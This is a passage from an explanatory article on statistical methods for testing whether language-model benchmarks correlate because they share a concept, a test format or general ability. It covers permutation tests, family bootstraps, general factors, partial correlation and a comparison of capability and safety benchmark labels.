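3. Count how many of these $2r+1$ positions, including the original one, give a correlation at least as strong as the original. Call this number $B$ and calculate $u = B/(r+1)$.

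One can then treat $u$ like a p-value. Sliding preserves the autocorrelation within each column. The proof requires at least one column to be stationary, which roughly means its distribution stays the same over time. A rising score therefore needs detrending first.

The test needs a large number of checkpoints. Because $B$ is at least 1, reaching $u = 0.05$ requires $r = 19$, which removes 38 rows. That leaves 162 of OLMo3's 200 checkpoints but only two of Apertus's 40, so the test is feasible for OLMo3 but not for Apertus.

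Permutation tests can also check whether datasets that test the same concept correlate more strongly than others. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for 13 tasks and 45 models, after removing general ability from the scores. The seven pairs of tasks from the same family had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the 71 pairs from different families. Shuffling the "same family" and "different family" labels among the 78 pairs 20,000 times gave a p-value of 0.009.

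That figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Each task appears in 12 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and one unusual task can affect many of them. Shuffling the tasks between families is safer because it keeps all of a task's correlations together. The Mantel test works this way, and Desai and colleagues use a version of it to compare the influence of concept and test format.

The flipped-label experiment has too few datasets to give a small p-value when datasets are shuffled instead of pairs. Leaving aside the two Emotion datasets, it has four sentiment datasets and two topic datasets, and there are only 15 ways to divide six datasets into groups of four and two. Even if the real division gave the clearest contrast, the p-value would be 1/15, or 0.067. Adding checkpoints wouldn't lower this minimum, but adding two more topic datasets would lower it to 1/70, provided the test distinguishes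 sentiment from topic.

### Bootstrapping by model family

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the table's rows with replacement and recalculating the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. With finished models, resampling single rows would make the interval too narrow, because models from the same family share training data and methods.

Desai and colleagues therefore resample whole families of models. Their 53 models belong to 31 families, and each round draws 31 families with replacement and includes every model in each. If models in the same family behaved identically, the 53 models would provide only as much information as 31 independent models. For a correlation of 0.43, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.63 with 53 independent models and 0.09 to 0.68 with 31.

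The method needs a reasonable number of families. Qian and colleagues' 11 models come from only four, and many draws would contain just two or three. Their own bootstrap resamples the test questions, so it measures how much the ranking of these 11 models depends on the choice of questions. The average Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.76 in mathematics but 0.58 in knowledge and understanding. This bootstrap can't show whether 11 other models would produce the same correlations between benchmarks.

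For checkpoints, the equivalent of a family is a stretch of consecutive checkpoints. A block bootstrap draws such stretches and joins them together, keeping each checkpoint's scores on the two datasets paired. Blocks should be longer than a typical episode of success or failure, or the bootstrap will break up the episodes and make the interval too narrow, but short enough to leave many blocks. With 200 checkpoints and episodes of about five checkpoints, blocks of ten would be a reasonable start, and also trying blocks of 20 would show how much the interval depends on block length.

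## Removing what all the datasets have in common

Across finished models, nearly every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, because stronger models do better on almost everything. This is probably why benchmarks as different as IFEval (following instructions) and EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) correlate so strongly. Even a precise correlation can therefore reveal little about a concept that two datasets share. To find out whether they share anything more specific, a researcher has to estimate what all the datasets have in common and remove it.

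### The general factor

In 1904 Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. A general factor for language models is similarly one dimension of ability that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. Researchers estimate it with factor analysis or with principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

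Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) did early work of this kind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and that their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence.

Three estimates from 2026 give similar or higher figures. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used published scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called WILD by running every model on every task themselves. Krakauer collected scores from technical reports and outside evaluations.

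| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained by one factor | Rough average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring | 75% | 0.75 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks from 27 datasets | Principal components | Almost 70% | 0.70 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% | 0.88 |

The last column is a conversion that makes the percentages easier to compare. If $K$ tests all correlate equally at $\bar r$, the first principal component explains a share of

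$$\frac{1+(K-1)\bar r}{K}$$

With five unrelated tests, this is already 20%, so a small set of benchmarks produces a higher percentage than a large one with the same correlations. (Principal axis factoring counts only the variance that the tests share, so its percentage is close to the average correlation without any conversion.)

Krakauer's 90% comes from a small number of models that span a wide range, from Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. Their scores on the general factor rise with release date, so in this sample the factor is hard to distinguish from the general progress of the field. When Krakauer splits the models by period and uses four benchmarks, the factor's share is 92% for eight models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards. He connects the fall with the arrival of specialised reasoning models, which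 may be right, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. The recent models also differ less in overall strength, which by itself lowers correlations.

One pair of benchmarks in the same study hardly correlates at all. HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, have a correlation of 0.04, which Krakauer takes as a sign that the two skills are nearly independent. A narrow range of scores is at least as likely an explanation. MMLU-Pro is a newer test, so its scores come mainly from recent models, and these are all good at HumanEval. Krakauer also accepts pairs with as few as five models in common. If this pair had only five, its 95% interval would run from −0.87 to 0.89. (The paper says that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs. The 28 fits a separate set of eight benchmarks,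 which doesn't include MMLU-Pro and in which the lowest correlation is 0.42.)

A general factor doesn't require a single mechanism. Krakauer lists several other reasons for scores to rise together: developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping text from the internet, and optimise for well-known benchmarks. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related point about people. If every test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will correlate to the extent that their abilities overlap, even if no general ability exists.

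The factor is still useful for prediction. Krumdick and colleagues estimated a model's abilities from its answers to 16 well-chosen questions and predicted its accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. But the factor doesn't capture all the differences between models. With 128 questions, a method with several dimensions of ability was more accurate on every task than a method with only one.

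Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible example of such a specific connection. They gave models an image version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing grids of patterns. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning. General ability can't explain the higher correlation if the Raven's scores hardly correlate with general ability. However, the 0.87 comes from only six models, so its 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.99.

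Removing the general factor matters most when a benchmark is meant to measure something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. A developer can raise a safety score on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model, and two such benchmarks can correlate even if they measure no aspect of safety in common.

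### Partial correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two sets of scores after a third variable has been regressed out of both. One predicts each test score from general ability, subtracts the prediction and correlates the remainders, which statisticians call residuals. A model's residual shows how much better or worse it does on a test than its general ability would suggest. If both predictions are straight lines, there is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations:

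$$r_{AB\cdot G} = \frac{r_{AB}-r_{AG}\,r_{BG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AG}^2)(1-r_{BG}^2)}}$$

Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with general ability. If general ability were the only connection between them, they would correlate at 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. The observed correlation is only 0.08 higher, so general ability accounts for most of it. Dividing that difference by 0.28, the share of each test's variance that general ability leaves unexplained, gives a partial correlation that is also 0.28, by coincidence.

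The result is very sensitive to how strongly the tests correlate with general ability:

| Correlation of each test with general ability | Partial correlation between the tests |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | −0.05 |

With a few dozen models, sampling error can easily change an estimated correlation by 0.05, so a single partial correlation between two highly correlated benchmarks deserves little confidence.

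Noise in the measure of general ability biases the partial correlation upwards, because controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the effect of general ability. If two benchmarks both have a true correlation of 0.85 with general ability, but the measure has a reliability of 0.90, the observed correlations fall to 0.81 and the partial correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.43. Averaging over many benchmarks makes the measure more reliable.

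The average used to control for general ability should leave out A and B, the two benchmarks being compared. Otherwise, a model that does unusually well on A will have a higher average, which makes its score on B look worse than expected. If $K$ benchmarks have only general ability in common, regressing out their average leaves residuals that correlate at $-1/(K-1)$. This is −0.25 for five benchmarks and −0.11 for ten, so negative partial correlations in a small set may be an artefact of the method.

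In the flipped-label experiment, scores on a topic dataset could serve as a control for a general ability to swap labels, but this would make almost no difference. Even if sentiment and topic scores correlated at 0.1, the 0.43 correlation between SST-2 and IMDB would only fall to 0.42.

### Fine-tuning runs on natural language inference

Boglioni and colleagues apply partial correlation within fine-tuning runs. Model size and pre-training stay fixed within a run, but test scores still have a common cause because a model that learns its training task better will probably do better on related tests. They therefore regress out accuracy on the training task, which they call in-domain accuracy.

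The main forerunner of their study, Sun and colleagues' comparison of rankings in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), had no such control.

The task is natural language inference, which means deciding how two sentences relate. "A woman is playing the violin" entails "A woman is making music", contradicts "Nobody is making music", and is neutral about "The woman is famous". Boglioni and colleagues removed the neutral pairs because datasets differ in how they label them. This left a yes-or-no question on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

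They fine-tuned each model on either SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on the other one and six more datasets:

| Dataset | Source or purpose |
|---|---|
| SNLI | Sentence pairs based on image captions |
| MNLI | Ten genres of written and spoken English |
| SciTail | Science exam questions |
| WNLI | Working out what a pronoun refers to |
| RTE | General entailment |
| HANS | Cases in which three simple heuristics fail |
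| ANLI | Examples that people devised to fool models |
| PAWS | Misleading paraphrases made by scrambling words |

The last three are adversarial, meaning their makers designed them to catch models that rely on surface patterns. If a model learns to judge entailment properly, its accuracy should improve on all seven test sets together, rather than only on those where shortcuts work.

The eight models were OPT at four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, OLMo2 at 7, 13 and 32 billion, and SmolLM at 3 billion. In the main experiment, each model learned from only 128 examples, in three separate runs. The analysis has four steps:

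1. Measure accuracy on the training task and on all seven test sets at several checkpoints, and drop the first two checkpoints, when training is least stable.
2. For each test set, fit a curve that predicts its accuracy from in-domain accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy at each checkpoint.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the residuals of each pair of test sets.

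For step 2 they use a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve instead of a straight line.

They found no pattern that holds across models. The correlations don't consistently strengthen with size, and the same two test sets can have a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. RTE and PAWS are an extreme case:

| Model | RTE with PAWS after training on MNLI | RTE with PAWS after training on SNLI |
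|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.28 | −0.64 |
| OPT 13B | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| OPT 30B | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.99 | −0.58 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.93 | −0.12 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.56 | 0.61 |

OLMo2 7B's correlation of −0.99 between RTE and PAWS means that when a checkpoint does better on RTE than its MNLI accuracy predicts, it does worse than predicted on PAWS. Both accuracies can still rise over the run. At the checkpoint with the best MNLI accuracy, the model averages 63% on RTE and 59% on PAWS, above chance on both.

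Boglioni and colleagues conclude that tests of generalisation need several datasets. This seems right, because a good result on one unfamiliar test set is clearly a poor predictor of the result on the next. After training on SNLI, for example, OPT 30B scores 86% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS. It is less clear whether the individual partial correlations are stable enough to interpret, because the published values have no confidence intervals and many come from scores close to chance. OLMo2 13B, which has the partial correlation of −0.93, averages only 54% on RTE and 55% on PAWS at its best MNLI checkpoint.

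Smooth learning curves may also make the correlations more extreme. OLMo2's accuracies change smoothly during fine-tuning, while OPT's swing up and down. Residuals that drift slowly in one direction can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated, because neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent. When Boglioni and colleagues used 64 examples instead of 128, the correlation between RTE and PAWS after training on MNLI went from −0.93 to 0.41 in OLMo2 13B. It changed less in the 7B model, from −0.99 to −0.87, but with 64 examples this model is also close to chance on both test sets.

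They also report that SmolLM, the newest of the models, has consistently higher average partial correlations than OPT 2.7B, a model of similar size from 2022, and they interpret this as more stable generalisation. Their published matrices show this difference for only one of the two training sets, MNLI. After training on it, all 21 of SmolLM's correlations are positive and average about 0.61, compared with 0.02 for OPT 2.7B. After training on SNLI, the averages are 0.12 for SmolLM and 0.14 for OPT 2.7B.

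SmolLM's correlations after training on SNLI have a low average, but the test sets fall into two groups. SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS all correlate positively with one another, from 0.35 to 0.83. MNLI and WNLI correlate with each other at 0.70, but nine of their ten correlations with the other five test sets are negative. OPT 30B has a similar division after training on either dataset. Each model may have a few groups of test sets that improve together, with different groups in different models. The lack of a common trend across all eight models therefore doesn't mean that the correlations within each model are random. But before drawing conclusions from such groups, one should check whether they still appear when in-domain accuracy is removed in a different way.

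### How the regression affects the result

Boglioni and colleagues also repeated their analysis with straight lines in place of smooth curves. In OPT 30B, the correlation between SNLI and WNLI after training on MNLI changed from 0.51 to −0.87, and the correlation between MNLI and WNLI after training on SNLI changed from 0.75 to −0.59. The division described above therefore depends on the curve. The results for RTE and PAWS after training on MNLI changed as well:

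| Model | Smooth curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.63 | −0.33 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.28 | −0.27 |
| OPT 13B | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| OPT 30B | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Both columns use the same accuracies and differ only in the method of removing in-domain accuracy, yet three of the eight correlations change sign and the −0.99 disappears.

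An invented example shows how this can happen. Accuracy on two test sets, A and B, rises from 50% to 68% as in-domain accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. The gains on A come late and the gains on B come early:

| In-domain accuracy | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Residual on A (straight line) | Residual on B (straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% | +2 | −2 |
| 70% | 52% | 60% | −2 | +2 |
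| 80% | 58% | 66% | −2 | +2 |
| 90% | 68% | 68% | +2 | −2 |

The raw correlation is 0.84, but the residuals from the straight-line fits have a correlation of exactly −1. In-domain accuracy completely determines both scores in this example, so the −1 arises only because one relationship curves upwards and the other downwards. If both curved upwards, the residuals would have a correlation of +1. Smooth curves would fit all the points and leave no residuals to correlate.

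This is a good reason to prefer the smooth curve, as Boglioni and colleagues do. The curve explained 62% of the variance in test accuracy on average, compared with 45% for the straight line. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit better, so these percentages aren't decisive. An example they plot is more persuasive, because the residuals from the straight line still vary systematically with in-domain accuracy, while those from the smooth curve don't.

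However, a curve that is too flexible can fit noise in the data and remove real shared failures along with the effect of in-domain accuracy. The fit also varies between test sets. For OLMo2 32B trained on 32 SNLI examples, the curve explains 86% of the variance on RTE but only 23% on MNLI. Across datasets, test sets with a better fit tended to have higher partial correlations (a correlation of 0.4), which Boglioni and colleagues leave as an open question. A cautious researcher would try several regressions and rely only on correlations that keep roughly the same size and sign across them.

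### When the control contains the concept

Partial correlation works as intended when the control variable measures only a nuisance, such as a model's general strength. If the control also measures the concept that the two datasets might share, even a perfect regression can remove some of the correlation that the test is meant to detect.

In-domain accuracy is a control of this kind. If fine-tuning on MNLI teaches a model to judge entailment, its accuracy will rise on RTE and SciTail as well as on MNLI. Regressing out MNLI accuracy then removes much of the improvement in the shared ability.

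Suppose a single ability to judge entailment correlates at 0.90 with accuracy on each of three datasets, MNLI, A and B, and nothing else connects them. Every pair then correlates at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. After MNLI is regressed out, the correlation between A and B falls to

$$\frac{0.81-0.81^2}{1-0.81^2} = 0.45$$

If MNLI measured the ability perfectly, it would correlate at 0.90 with A and B, and the partial correlation between A and B, controlling for MNLI, would be zero. The better the training task measures the ability, the less evidence of that ability remains after controlling for the task. The partial correlation can therefore be near zero even if a model uses exactly the same ability on every dataset.

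Boglioni and colleagues' analysis is still valid despite this, because they test whether doing well on one unfamiliar test set predicts doing well on another, beyond what in-domain accuracy already predicts. That is what someone choosing test sets needs to know. The raw correlations also matter when asking whether a model has learned entailment as a concept, and the answer to that question probably lies between the raw and partial values.

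Controlling for in-domain accuracy can also create a negative correlation between unrelated scores. Suppose MNLI accuracy depends equally on two unrelated things, a grasp of entailment and a shortcut such as answering "Yes" when two sentences share many words. Accuracy on test set A depends only on the grasp of entailment, and accuracy on test set B depends only on the shortcut. The raw correlation between A and B is zero. But among checkpoints with the same MNLI accuracy, those with a better grasp of entailment must rely less on the shortcut, so they do better on A and worse on B. If there is no noise, the partial correlation is −1.

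This could explain some of the negative values for RTE and PAWS. Scrambled sentences share nearly all their words with the originals, so a shortcut based on shared words should fail on PAWS but may well succeed on RTE. If so, RTE should also correlate negatively with the other adversarial sets, and the adversarial sets should correlate positively with one another.

OLMo2 13B fits this prediction after training on MNLI. RTE correlates at −0.75 with HANS, −0.95 with ANLI and −0.93 with PAWS, and the three adversarial sets correlate with one another at 0.59 to 0.85. But SciTail, which isn't adversarial, behaves like the adversarial sets in this model. The prediction fails for OLMo2 7B, where HANS correlates slightly positively with RTE (0.22) and negatively with PAWS (−0.28). The explanation is possible for the 13B model, but its scores are too close to chance to be strong evidence.

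The general factor has a similar problem, because what it measures depends on which benchmarks go into it. If most of them require mathematical reasoning, the factor will partly measure mathematical reasoning, and regressing it out will weaken the correlation between two mathematics tests more than that between two tests of social bias. Using a broad set of benchmarks reduces this risk, as does leaving out A, B and every other benchmark that plausibly tests the same concept as they do.

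In the flipped-label experiment, a topic dataset is a reasonable control, but another sentiment dataset would be a bad one. If Rotten Tomatoes correlated at 0.50 with both SST-2 and IMDB, regressing it out would reduce the correlation between those two from 0.43 to 0.24. Much of the lost correlation could come from the concept of sentiment, which the experiment was designed to detect.

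## Same concept or same test format: evidence from 56 benchmarks

The four sentiment datasets in the flipped-label experiment share both the concept of sentiment and the labels Positive and Negative, so their correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 could come from either. Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires. Two questionnaires about unrelated traits can correlate just because some people tick "agree" more readily than others. To separate the two influences, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing the correlations.

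### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Take two concepts, sentiment and topic, and two formats, multiple choice and written answers. Crossing them gives four tests. Here are invented correlations between the tests, with each test's reliability in brackets:

| | Sentiment, multiple choice | Topic, multiple choice | Sentiment, written | Topic, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
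| Topic, multiple choice | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Sentiment, written | 0.65 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Topic, written | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

These tests measure their concepts well. The two sentiment tests correlate at 0.65 despite their different formats, and so do the two topic tests, which shows convergence. The tests also discriminate between concepts, since tests of different concepts correlate less, at 0.30 if they share a format and 0.10 if they don't. The reliabilities should be the highest values, according to the criteria in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper that uses the matrix.

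If the correlations were reversed, with 0.65 between two multiple-choice tests and 0.30 between two sentiment tests, a high correlation between multiple-choice tests would be poor evidence that they test the same concept.

The example follows a simple rule. Suppose general ability accounts for a share $g^2$ of the variance in each test's scores, the concept for $a^2$ and the format for $b^2$, and these influences are independent. Then

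$$r = g^2 + a^2\,[\text{same concept}] + b^2\,[\text{same format}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the two tests share that property and 0 if they don't. The table uses shares of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.15 is noise. For any two of the four sentiment datasets both brackets are 1, so their correlations can't separate $a^2$ from $b^2$.

Two papers apply these ideas to language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as MATH and FrontierMath should agree to some degree if they both measure mathematical reasoning. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a full matrix in which the methods are direct questions, paraphrases and questions in another language. If a model can interpret a Bengali idiom when asked in English but not in Bengali, its English score is a poor measure of how well it understands figurative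 language.

### How Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks

Most existing benchmarks test one concept in one format, so they don't cover every combination of concept and format. Desai and colleagues therefore compare group averages to test whether benchmarks with the same concept label correlate strongly and those with different labels correlate less.

The labels come from short descriptions of each benchmark's concept, taken from the paper that introduced it, with similar descriptions merged. Seventeen benchmarks received one of four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarization). The other 39 received one of seven safety labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior or bias). Some labels cover very different things. For example, "unsafe behavior" includes a test of knowledge useful for building weapons and a test of sycophancy,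 the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The open models among the 53 range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. All 53 answered without examples in the prompt. Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on every pair of benchmarks.

The analysis left out the eight benchmarks mentioned earlier, including IMDB, where models scored too similarly with ordinary labels, and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles with a format problem. The bAbI prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong. This is a clear format effect, because a model that followed the instruction could not get those questions right.

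### Capability labels and safety labels

The 48 remaining benchmarks gave very different results for capability and safety. Capability benchmarks with the same label correlate with each other, but a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark typically agree as well as two reasoning benchmarks do. Excluding summarization, which does differ from the other capabilities, the average correlation is practically the same for benchmarks that share a capability label as for those that don't (the difference rounds to 0.00). Separate reasoning and knowledge scores therefore provide less independent information about how a model ranks than you would expect from their labels.

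Benchmarks with the same safety label correlate much less, by 0.29 on average. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs have correlations near or below zero, so two bias benchmarks can rank the same models in unrelated or opposite orders.

A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmarks are bad. DecodingTrust-Fair penalises a model for treating demographic groups differently, while another bias benchmark rewards a model for recognising when different treatment is appropriate. A model that ignores race and gender could do well on the first and badly on the second, and both scores could be accurate. Desai and colleagues also don't treat weak correlations as evidence of poor construction, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

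Four safety labels (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior) correlate more strongly with capability than with other safety labels, by an average of 0.04 in absolute correlation. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that many safety scores follow general capability, although the difference is small.

Ignoring the sign matters here because privacy and unsafe behavior correlate negatively with capability. A negative correlation is almost inevitable for the weapons-knowledge test, since a model that knows more gets a worse safety score. The test also counts refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so its score reflects its willingness to answer as much as its knowledge.

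Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks have an average correlation of −0.42. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless ones. A model that refuses nearly everything will do well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. The negative correlation therefore suggests that the benchmarks work as intended, and that both kinds partly measure a single tendency to refuse but score it in opposite directions.

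To check whether old models were responsible for these results, Desai and colleagues split the models by release date. The gap between capability and safety was larger among the 26 models released from October 2024 onwards (0.38) than among the 27 older ones (0.21). The correlation between refusal and over-refusal was negative in both groups.

### How much the format contributes

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race, which comes close to Campbell and Fiske's design. If gender bias is a single concept, the gender score from the bias benchmark BBQ should agree more with DecodingTrust-Fair's gender score than with BBQ's own race score.

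Desai and colleagues instead found that scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated more strongly than scores from different benchmarks for the same group, by 0.72 on average. Because no correlation can exceed 1, the average for different benchmarks can be at most 0.28. Some of the agreement within a benchmark may be real, since a model that relies on gender stereotypes may well rely on racial ones too. But that doesn't explain why gender scores from different benchmarks agree so little.

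A second analysis concerns the way benchmarks are scored. Some use multiple choice, some compare a free answer with a reference text, and some use a judge, a separate language model that reads each answer and decides, for example, whether it is a refusal. Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks with the labels reasoning, comprehension and refusal and fitted a regression in which each pair of benchmarks is one data point:

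$$\rho_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{concept}}\,[\text{same concept}] + \beta_{\text{format}}\,[\text{same format}] + \text{error}$$

This has the same form as the rule for the matrix. If each bracket is 0 or 1, a coefficient estimates how much higher the correlation is for pairs that share that property, given the other one. The researchers ran the regression twice, with different definitions of "same format":

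| Format classes | Format coefficient | Concept coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free answers with exact matching, free answers with a judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judge, everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three classes, correlation is higher between benchmarks that share a concept and between those that share a test format, but the effect of format is twice as large. With two classes, the effect of concept disappears.

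However, the choice of benchmarks makes it hard to separate concept from format in the two-class version. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a judge, while none of the eight reasoning benchmarks or the two comprehension benchmarks do, so dividing the benchmarks by whether they use a judge is almost the same as dividing them into refusal and capability. Only nine of the 190 pairs among these 20 benchmarks share a concept but not a format class, and all nine include SGBench-mcq, which tests refusal with multiple-choice questions.

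SGBench-mcq groups with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the other refusal benchmarks, as expected if format mattered most. But it is only one benchmark, and choosing between two options is a different task from declining a request. The three-class result is more informative, because the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple-choice and exact-match tests.

The over-refusal benchmarks also use a judge, yet they correlate negatively with refusal, which is a good reason not to attribute too much to the judge. Desai and colleagues left these benchmarks out of the regression because they come in only one format. Including them would have added 27 pairs in which both benchmarks use a judge but test different concepts, and would probably have lowered the format coefficient.

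The choice of judge seems to matter little. When Desai and colleagues replaced Qwen3-30B with Llama-3.3-70B on the four benchmarks that both had scored, none of the main results changed by more than 0.06. A better test of the judge's influence would be to have a judge score answers to reasoning questions, which would separate the effect of judge scoring from that of refusal.

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) took the more direct approach of keeping the questions and changing the format. They tested 13 open models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They replaced the letters that models usually pick from with dashes, had each model write out its answer in full, and used a program to match that answer to the most similar option.

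To see how well models can score without understanding a question, the researchers also wrote 1,000 questions made of random words, with four options each. They put the correct option in the same position in every test question and every example in the prompt. Guessing would give 25%, but some models scored above 95% in the usual format, and none averaged below 40%. In the alternative format, several models fell to near 25%.

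On the real benchmarks, most correlations between model rankings hardly changed, with a few exceptions. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, correlated more strongly with CommonsenseQA and with ARC, an easier science test. INCLUDE, which the researchers ran in four European languages, correlated less with the English benchmarks, and CommonsenseQA correlated less with MMLU-Pro.

A format effect can thus raise or lower a correlation. If the same trick raises scores on two benchmarks, models that use it will rank higher on both, which raises the correlation. A trick that works on only one of them adds noise and lowers it. With only 13 models, reversing the order of a single pair changes Kendall's coefficient by 0.026, and five benchmarks give ten correlations in which to find such changes. Some of the changes could easily be due to chance. Nowak and colleagues' explanations for them are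 plausible, but they proposed them only after seeing the results.

### When a benchmark fits another label better

BBQ also shows how a benchmark can measure something other than what its label suggests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong from the options Maria, John and "not answerable". The correct choice is "not answerable" because the text doesn't include that information. A model that chooses John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the information is missing.

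Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy is closer to reasoning than to bias by calculating

$$\text{mean } |\rho| \text{ with reasoning benchmarks} - \text{mean } |\rho| \text{ with other bias benchmarks}$$

The result was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy has more in common with reasoning. A new model could therefore improve on BBQ just by reasoning better, which matters because some developers use BBQ as their only measure of bias. According to Desai and colleagues' list of model releases, OpenAI did this for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

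The formula uses absolute values, so a strong negative correlation also counts as closeness. This is why DecodingTrust-Fair is 0.14 closer to knowledge than to bias. In this benchmark, a model uses attributes such as race, gender and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and gaps between groups lower its score. A model that has learned more about real income inequality may predict larger gaps and score worse.

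Not every safety benchmark would be relabelled as a capability benchmark under this test. For OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, the same calculation gave values between −0.62 and −0.52 for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so its current label fits much better than a capability label.

But a positive value is easier to get for a bias benchmark, because bias benchmarks correlate weakly with one another. The test also can't distinguish reasoning from general ability. BBQ accuracy may correlate with reasoning benchmarks only because stronger models do better on both, in which case it might correlate just as strongly with knowledge benchmarks.

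### One ability or two

All the results so far rely on overall scores, which don't show how models did on particular questions. In *Anchor Points* (2023), Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues had already correlated the probability of a correct answer on one question with the probability on another, across 87 combinations of model and prompt. They found that many questions in a dataset were nearly interchangeable. Using results from 60 of these combinations, they predicted another model's labels for 842 SST-2 phrases from its answers to 30 others. The predictions matched the labels that model, Falcon-7B, gave 92% of the time. They only compared questions within the same dataset.

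Desai and colleagues designed a test that compares two benchmarks using individual answers. It asks whether one ability per model is enough to predict the answers on both, or whether each model needs a separate ability for each benchmark. It starts from a standard formula for the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

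Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, it is 73%. The test then has five steps:

1. Record every model's answers to both benchmarks as 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), using the same number of questions from each.
2. Hide a random 20% of the answers.
3. Fit the formula to the rest twice, first with one ability per model for both benchmarks, then with a separate ability for each benchmark.
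4. Predict the hidden answers with each version and calculate the AUC.
5. Subtract the AUC for one ability from the AUC for two, and average the difference over ten random choices of hidden answers.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

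Suppose a model has an ability of 1 on benchmark A and −1 on benchmark B. For questions of difficulty 0, using two abilities would predict a 73% chance of a correct answer on A and 27% on B. A single ability of 0 would predict 50% on both, which is too low for A and too high for B. If the model is equally able on both benchmarks, the second ability doesn't improve the predictions, and the difference in AUC is close to zero.

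Thirty-seven of the benchmarks have suitable right-or-wrong answers. The average gains in AUC were:

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label (average) | 0.012 |
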